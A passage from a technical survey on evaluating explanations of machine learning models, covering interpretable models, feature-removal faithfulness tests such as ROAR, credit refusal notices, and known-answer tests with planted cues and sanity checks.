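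This reply is convincing for the many variants of LIME whose developers compared them only with the original, but less convincing as an account of how the field has learned. Garreau and von Luxburg could analyse the effect of LIME's settings because LIME existed, and researchers saw how much the value function matters after SHAP was in use. In both cases, a flawed method led to the right theoretical question. The proposal by Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly affects what a new method's developers should have to show, and doesn't call for a halt to new methods.

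### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Rudin's more basic objection is that people often don't need the black box. She calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

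A later paper by Rudin and others, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), points out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may be readable. Finding a readable one is a search problem. For models made of rules, Rudin proposes minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve in general, but the algorithm that produced the three-rule model of re-arrest took less than a minute on data from Florida. Rudin admits that readable models can take more computation, expertise and time to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from three rules that anyone can copy.

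Recent results support her on some problems. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable model with nine alternatives for detecting heart disease from survey answers. In the main comparison, the readable model scored 0.843 and the best alternative scored 0.844. The readable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that alternative took about 19 minutes. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that readable models that add up a separate effect for each feature lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on complex combinations of features.

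Ribeiro and colleagues agree with Rudin that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, so they disagree mainly about how often that happens. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features and weakest for language, where Ribeiro and colleagues' doubts still apply to most models in use.

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, since they can't match the model everywhere. Her example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Any surrogate fitted only to recorded cases runs a serious risk of this error. LIME and SHAP with independent filling-in are less exposed to it, because they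 change the model's actual inputs separately.

The general argument also goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, the statement that clearing only her missed payment would not get the loan applicant her loan is exactly true and much shorter than the model. A proof that some features are sufficient for a prediction is also true. Rudin's objection applies better to surrogates, which incorrectly predict the model's output for some inputs.

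Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend even approximate explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They argue that human experts often can't describe how they really reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how a system's output would change with a different patient. They cite a study in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy with an AI system by 4.7 percentage points, though they acknowledge other studies in which explanations made decisions worse. This defence suits doctors, who can weigh an explanation against other evidence, but not a lender that has a legal duty to state its actual reasons.

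Rudin also objects that a black box with an explainer gives people two things to troubleshoot. If an explanation looks odd, they may not know whether the model or the explainer is at fault, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Yet Rudin accepts that explanations can expose faults. She describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment, not the patient's condition. She writes that either a readable model or an explanation of the black box would have revealed this.

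She proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Under the milder rule, a lender could still choose a black box, but regulators and applicants could see how much accuracy, if any, the lender gained by using a model that needs a separate explanation.

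## Tests that remove the features an explanation names

If an explanation correctly names the features behind a prediction, removing those features should change the model's output. In the most common test of faithfulness, the tester removes the features with the highest attributions, runs the model again and compares the two scores. The test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation beforehand, and each removal takes only one more query to the model.

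A change in the output is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because removing almost any feature can change the output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather and climate models, therefore compares the ranking from Integrated Gradients with a random ranking and with one based on the size of the inputs. The test never removes the value of the forecast quantity six hours earlier at the same location. The network copies this input straight to its output, so removing it would make any ranking that put it first look faithful.

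### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, introduced two measures for explanations that name a set of features R:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here s is the model's score for the output we want to explain. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall when the features that produced it are removed. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should be enough to produce the score. The benchmark also contains passages that people marked as evidence, but agreement with those passages measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

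In the loan model, we can remove a problem by setting it to 0:

| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| short history | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| missed payment, high debt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| missed payment, short history | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

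If the lender's letter names one reason, the short history scores best on comprehensiveness and the missed payment scores best on sufficiency. If it names two, the missed payment and the debt score best on comprehensiveness, because the penalty disappears only when both are gone. The missed payment and the short history score best on sufficiency, because together they produce the full score of 0.9. The two measures favor different reasons even though we know the whole model and have made no measurement errors.

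### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution ranks all the features, so we can also test the whole ranking. A deletion curve shows the score as we remove features one by one, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order. We can summarise either curve by its average height. For n features, the deletion score is

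(1/(n + 1)) · Σ s(x without the top k features), for k = 0, …, n,

and the insertion score replaces "without" with "with only". A good ranking should make the score fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.625 |
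| a, c, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.675 |
| c, a, b | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 |

Swapping a and b makes no difference, so these rankings cover every case. The ranking a, c, b is the worst on deletion and the best on insertion.

Insertion and deletion tests also rank methods differently on real networks. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared 11 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). A variant of Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.038) but came seventh on insertion. The rankings differed less for a vision transformer, where Grad-CAM came first on insertion and fourth on deletion.

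Testers can also count changed decisions instead of measuring changes in the score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer changes. By that measure, a, b, c is the best ranking for the loan applicant, because removing features in that order gets her the loan after two removals, while the other rankings take three. The paper points out that measuring changes in probability would favour Value Zeroing, which computes its attributions by setting features to zero and measuring the effect on the prediction. The tests that deleted sentences favoured ContextCite for the same reason.

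### Infidelity

None of these measures uses the size of the attributions. Explanation infidelity does, by treating the attributions as predictions of how much the score will change:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )².

I is a random alteration of the input, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and the sum is the change that the attributions predict. Lower values are better.

An explanation's infidelity depends on which alterations we choose. For the loan applicant, the gradient gives attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2, and Shapley values give 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. If we remove one problem at a time, the gradient predicts every change correctly, so its infidelity is 0, compared with 0.042 for Shapley values. If we remove every possible group of problems equally often, the infidelity is 0.071 for the gradient and 0.036 for Shapley values. The gradient does worse because it fails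 to predict the change when the missed payment and the debt are removed together.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four yes-or-no features and three candidate explanations, and each criterion ranks a different explanation first. The model is an ordinary one, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

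### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

A more serious objection is that the altered inputs are often off-distribution. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in an image network's training data. If the score falls, the network may have lost information it was using, or the grey holes themselves may have lowered the score.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

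They also showed that testing without retraining can make a bad explanation look good. They used an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information, and ranked those four last. Removing features in this worst possible order still quickly reduced the original model's accuracy. With a retrained model, accuracy held steady until the 12 useless features had been removed.

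Explanation methods that query a model on altered inputs have the same weakness, and a developer can deliberately build a model that misleads them.

### What to put in the gap

The effect of removing a pixel depends on what replaces it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with black, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and several other fillings. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the filling, so a researcher could choose one that favours a particular method.

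They prove that even with a linear model, the best explanation method can depend on how the test changes features. Setting a feature to zero changes the model's output by the feature's weight times its value. Methods that rank features by that product, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, therefore get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight alone, perform best.

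Insertion scores looked much steadier across 11 fillings and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues found a worrying reason. Insertion starts from an image that is nothing but filling, and about 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still very unlike the training data. Methods therefore score well if they quickly make the image resemble that data. In the deletion test, about 80% of the score accumulates while the image still resembles the training data.

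An ideal filling would remove the information and leave the image looking normal. None of the common fillings that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and using a separate model to paint over the gap did not solve the problem. With most fillings, the network confidently recognised some class in an image made entirely of the filling, so these fillings weren't neutral. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image for each network that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer, and taking the replacement pixels from that image. This is a better compromise, but each network then has its own filling, which makes results harder to compare between networks.

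There is also an argument for testing an explanation with the same reference input it used. If an attribution describes the difference between an applicant and someone with no problems, replacing her missed payment with the population average tests a different claim. But this means using different tests for methods that have different references.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate lost information from unfamiliarity. It works as follows:

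1. Explain the model's prediction for every image in the training and test data.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

The new network is trained on altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 versions of the methods on three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each setting. Their controls were random rankings and a simple filter that marks edges, neither of which depends on the network.

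With retraining, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did less damage than removing random pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad was also no better than random. All the basic methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, both did far better than random.

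But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one being explained. In the earlier lending example, missed payments and late fees always coincide, and the model uses only the missed payments. A correct explanation names the missed payments. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model uses the late fees instead and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended watching for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last of a group of redundant features is removed. Such redundancy is normal in photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

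#### Scores that improve without better explanations

An explanation can also score well on ROAR without being good. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) removed half the pixels from photographs of birds in two ways that did not depend on the network. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random, and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Explanations that mark large, connected areas therefore tend to score better on ROAR.

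Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of real methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels.

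An explanation that carries no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a correct one. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two unrelated features, but some models use the second. For those models, a method that correctly identifies the feature used will name the second, and the label remains easy to predict after that feature is removed. A rule that always names the first feature, whatever the model does, gets a better score because removing that feature leaves nothing from which to predict the label.

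Researchers designed later tests to fix other faults. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the developers of one such test, ROAD, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole would reveal a bird. ROAD fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels and skips the retraining. Blurring also improved ROAD scores in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

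#### Keeping features instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives another reason for ROAR's strange results. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions stay in the image. A pixel with a negative attribution can still be informative, because it may belong to the object but count even more strongly for another class. Once the positive pixels are gone, a retrained network can learn to recognise the object from the negative ones.

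Part of a bird can get a negative attribution because the probability a network gives one class also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network is undecided between two classes, and a feature raises the raw score of the first by 1 and that of the second by 2. The probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, so the feature counts against the first class even though it raised that class's score.

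The simplest correction is to remove the pixels with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. Cai and colleagues also reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining, so high accuracy is a good sign. This tests whether the method found features the model uses, without requiring it to find every useful feature in the data. To save time, they also propose retraining only the network's last layer, starting from the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. Retraining only the last layer also keeps the test closer to the model the explanation describes, because the earlier layers stay the same.

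They first reproduced ROAR's result that gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all do worse than random. When they kept features instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three of their small datasets. Their summary measure is the gap between accuracy when the test removes unimportant pixels and accuracy when it removes important ones. A larger gap is better:

| Network and data | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with noise |
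|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | – |
| WideResNet, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients nearly failed on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the network's score may be flat along most of the path from the reference, or effects may cancel. With an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), for example, Integrated Gradients gives both features of (x₁ − x₂)² an attribution of 0, because they are equal all along the line between the two points. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which would explain why the noisy version did so well.

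These results make the original verdict on gradient methods much less convincing, but they are weaker evidence that Integrated Gradients is faithful. Cai and colleagues expected it to score best on theoretical grounds and treated that result as a sign that their test works, so the same result can't also confirm the theory. Their test also removes pixels by setting them to the reference value that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it an advantage over methods without a reference. And when Hooker and colleagues tried keeping features instead of removing them in 2018, all the methods got similar scores.

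### Filling the gap from an adversarial copy

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both retraining and obvious holes. They make an adversarial copy of the input by changing it in small steps, each in a direction that makes the model's error larger, while keeping every change within a fixed limit. They then copy values from it into only the features they want to remove:

altered input = (1 − M) · x + M · x_adv,

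where M is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the others. They set the limit so that replacing every feature reduces the model to guessing.

They replace the most important features first in one run and the least important first in another. A faithful ranking should do more damage in the first run, so they average the difference in accuracy:

(1/K) · Σ [accuracy, least important first − accuracy, most important first] / [original accuracy − accuracy with everything replaced].

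This formula also checks the filling. A random ranking contains no information, so its result should be close to zero. If it isn't, the filling itself creates a difference. Across images, sound recordings and recordings of brain activity, AIM usually came closer to zero than either filling with zeros or estimating the missing values from their neighbours.

Hsieh and colleagues also asked whether the two runs rank the explanation methods in the same order. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. Its advantage was smallest for images, where it led in five of nine. They point out that a filling that leaves useful information behind can give the same wrong ranking in both runs, so consistency is not enough.

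The choice of filling again changed which methods looked most faithful. For the frequency patterns of sound recordings, the methods that looked most faithful with the other two fillings were among the least faithful according to AIM. The experiment doesn't show which ranking is right, and Hsieh and colleagues say they still need to test AIM on artificial data where the relevant features are known. An adversarial copy is designed to mislead the network, so it may be off-distribution even if it looks normal to a person. The test may also favour explanations based on gradients, because the network's gradients determine the replacement values.

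### What an explanation claims

Better replacement values for the removed features would not end the disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the loan model, where removing a problem just describes another applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria disagree because they test different claims. A letter that names the short history could mean that the applicant's score would fall without it, which is true, or that the short history was enough for the refusal, which is false. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim, but a list of features doesn't specify which claim is meant.

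They propose a framework that writes each criterion in the form

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs we compare with the original. The rule ℓ gives each comparison a mark according to what the explanation claims, and A combines the marks into one number. They show that eight published criteria fit this form, including these:

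| Criterion | Altered inputs | Claim under test | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random alterations | the attributions predict each change in the score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced, all of the same size | larger attributions go with larger changes | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | the score depends on these features | one comparison |
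| Sufficiency | only the named features kept | these features support the score | one comparison |
| Insertion curve | top features restored step by step | the top features restore the score early | average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other reasons why the criteria might disagree. One is that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They reject this because all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's outputs. The other is that the criteria are imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They reject this because each criterion defines a different quantity, as the loan model illustrates, so more accurate measurement would not make the criteria agree.

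That second argument holds only for the framework's criteria. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps does have a rival idea of faithfulness that no criterion in the framework could test. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 could do well on every comparison of inputs and outputs. The framework also leaves out ROAR, because ROAR changes the model.

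If the criteria test different claims, no single criterion can be best for every purpose. Anyone who uses one has to show that it tests the claim their explanation needs to support. Shanklin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the letters that US lenders send to applicants they reject.

### Credit refusal notices

The duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is implemented by federal rules called Regulation B. Under the official interpretation, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. In 2022, the federal consumer finance regulator stated that the duty applies fully when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation remain in force.

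The law doesn't require a notice to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it doesn't require lenders to use any particular method to choose the reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

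Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. It groups related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and names the factors that contribute most. The score is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing reasons this way is the same as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure selects for a form of faithfulness, although its designers didn't describe it that way.

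#### The approved applicant in the comparison

The procedure allows several choices of reference applicant. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a very favourable one, at the 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who only just qualified, as one of the official examples does. The notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, and it is also meant to help people see where they fell short. Comparing them with an ideal borrower is less useful for that.

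We can apply the procedure to the loan model by treating its risk score as a probability of default. Only two of the eight possible applicants get a loan, so there are two possible references:

| Approved reference applicant | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no problems | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| short history only | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |

With the ideal applicant as the reference, a letter that gives one reason cites the short history. The short history gets a value of zero if the reference is the applicant closer to the threshold, because that applicant was approved with the same short history. The ranking also depends on the scale. On the plain risk score, the Shapley values were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, so the short history came last even with the ideal applicant as the reference.

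#### Factors that act together

The purposes of the law are less helpful when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Overdue payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names the overdue payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had a wrong figure for an applicant's credit use, the letter wouldn't prompt her to look for the error.

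That is a weakness of the procedure, because Congress wanted the notices to help people correct errors and improve their applications. The notices are also supposed to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to reveal their real reasons, and dividing responsibility for a joint effect may be reasonable for that purpose.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail for our loan applicant. The letter would name only her short history, and correcting that would still leave her without a loan. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases, and they don't specify how to mark each comparison or combine the marks. They recommend that anyone who evaluates explanations publish the criterion and the reasons for choosing it, so that others can challenge the choice.

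## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Researchers can check an explanation against the model's behaviour by removing features, but they still don't know what the correct explanation is. They can instead build cases where they know at least part of the answer beforehand. These known-answer tests work like controls in a laboratory experiment. In a positive control, researchers plant a reason for the model's prediction and check whether the explanation includes it, while in a negative control they destroy what the model has learned and check whether the explanation changes.

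### Readable models and invented data

The simplest positive control is to run the explanation method on a readable model, which the method treats as a black box. The right answer is known because anyone can read it off the model. Nauta and colleagues call this a white box check, and Ribeiro and colleagues used one to test LIME on small decision trees and logistic regressions.

But even a readable model may not have a single correct explanation. The loan model's formula is fully known, but the missed payment's contribution is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the question. Designers of known-answer tests therefore usually choose cases where a few features clearly decide the outcome and the rest don't matter.

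Researchers can test explanations of neural networks with invented data that follow a known rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that the features that determine the labels may not be the ones that influence the model. If missed payments cause defaults but a model has learned to use the late fees that always accompany them, an explanation that names the fees is correct, yet a test based on the rule behind the data would mark it wrong. The framework instead measures how changing each feature affects the model. This is easier with invented data because the changes need not produce inputs unlike the training data.

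Some tests have weaker grounds for what they treat as the right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and takes the area of the shape as the correct heat map. This assumes that the network uses the shape, which is reasonable here but would be less safe for the outline of a bird in an ordinary photograph, where the network might use the background. Nauta and colleagues recommend at least reporting the network's accuracy, since a network that often gets the label wrong may not have learned the intended rule.

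### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, checked that their models really used the planted reason. They took two collections of film reviews and one of online comments, and added examples with made-up tokens that determined the label. They used three kinds of rule:

- Single token: one token means the first label and another means the second.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
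- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For each rule, they trained one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. They then tested both on new texts that all contained the planted tokens. The models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the labels right, which shows that they had learned the rule. The others got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still do their original task.

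One score for an explanation is its precision, the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k tokens with the highest attributions. Another is the mean rank, which is how far down the list of tokens, sorted by attribution, a reader has to go to find all the planted ones. If an explanation ranks the two planted tokens first and seventh, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Some of the most popular versions of explanation methods did badly even with simple rules. Another version, which earlier researchers had considered too simple, worked very well on BERT, a widely used language model. Details such as the reference input, or whether the method explains a probability or a raw score, could change the results considerably. A result for one version of a method may therefore not hold for other versions with the same name.

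### Texts assembled from different classes

Planting a word requires training a new model. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by joining texts with different labels into a "mosaic". A mosaic might contain two positive and two negative sentences from film reviews. The model's evidence for calling the mosaic positive should then be in the positive sentences, and its evidence against that label in the negative ones. The mosaics include only sentences that the model classifies correctly when given alone, so each presumably contains some evidence that the model uses.

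The score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the right place:

score = (P_target + N_other) / (P_target + N_other + P_other + N_target).

P and N are the total sizes of the positive and negative attributions, computed separately for the sentences of the target class and for the others. Dividing each sentence's total by its length keeps long sentences from dominating. If the target sentences have 0.6 positive and 0.1 negative attribution, and the others have 0.2 and 0.5, the score is (0.6 + 0.5)/1.4, or about 0.79. Random attributions score about 0.5.

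Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on three classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As a negative control, they also applied Integrated Gradients to a network with random weights. The average score on the short reviews fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high score depended on what the network had learned.

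The scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret. Gradient SHAP estimates much the same quantity as Integrated Gradients by sampling random points along the path, so its failure may be partly due to its settings. The test is also coarse, because an explanation can get a perfect score even if it picks the wrong words within the right sentence. And a mostly positive review can contain a complaint, so a correct explanation may point to that complaint, which lowers its score.

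### Cues that nobody suspects

People often use explanations to check whether a model relies on a spurious cue, such as the snow in the photographs of wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone who didn't already suspect it. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class in each dataset: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

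To confirm that a model used the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted the model as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

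| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, reliant model: similarity to a map of the tag alone (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal model: similarity to a map of the tag alone (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the two models' maps (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

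The first row suggests that someone who suspects the model relies on the tag can confirm it by looking at the map for a tagged image. But the second row shows that this confirmation could be wrong, because the maps highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to a map of the tag for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). All the methods did poorly on the blurred background. A heat map can mark the background but can't show that the blur is what matters.

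The third row represents someone who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave such a person no clear warning. The maps may still be faithful, since an untagged image has no tag to highlight. But a user has to choose the right images to explain, which is difficult without suspecting the cue.

They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some people received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

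| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the reliant model 3, a point lower than the normal one. The explanations therefore had some effect, but a 3 isn't a rejection. People rejected the model only when they had both the warning and TCAV, which tests for a cue that the user names.

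Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, questioned the measures behind this result. When they simulated heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known cue, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000. They proposed a different test that uses untagged and tagged images together. They trained 100 networks that relied on a cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. They measured the classifier's accuracy on explanations of networks it had not seen.

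For simple drawings of shapes, where the cue was a square, a stripe or random noise, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Explanations therefore contain information about a cue that people often can't see. However, the classifier learned from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained with that same cue, so this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which cue to look for.

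### From planted reasons to real ones

A cue that predicts the label in the training data may have little effect on the model, especially if the cue is unreliable. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) varies the cue's reliability. Its images show an item of clothing on an unrelated background, and a coloured patch, the type of background or an overall tint matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. With ten classes, chance would be 10%. One test set keeps the same link between cue and class, and another assigns the cues at random. A network that relies on the cue should do worse on the random set. If its accuracy falls only partway, it probably uses both the cue and the clothing, so the test can't treat either one alone as the right answer.

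Planted reasons also tend to be simpler than real ones. A made-up token that always decides the label is much easier to find than twenty ordinary words that each shift the score slightly. The networks in these experiments are also small compared with current language models, and a method may not work as well on a network with thousands of times as many parameters. Even at the same size, adding a cue and retraining produces a different model from the one in use. If a lender planted a false reason in a copy of its model and SHAP found it, that would be some evidence for SHAP, but it wouldn't confirm the reasons in any applicant's letter. Failures are more informative, because a method that misses an obvious planted reason is unlikely to find a subtle one.

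### Destroying what the model has learned

Negative controls can use the real model and data, and don't require anyone to know the right explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two that became standard. For the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. At each stage they explained the same image and compared the result with the original explanation. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others intact. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on the learned values of the randomised weights.

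For the second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It could reach over 95% accuracy on these images only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. An explanation that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the true labels can't be describing the relationship between images and labels.

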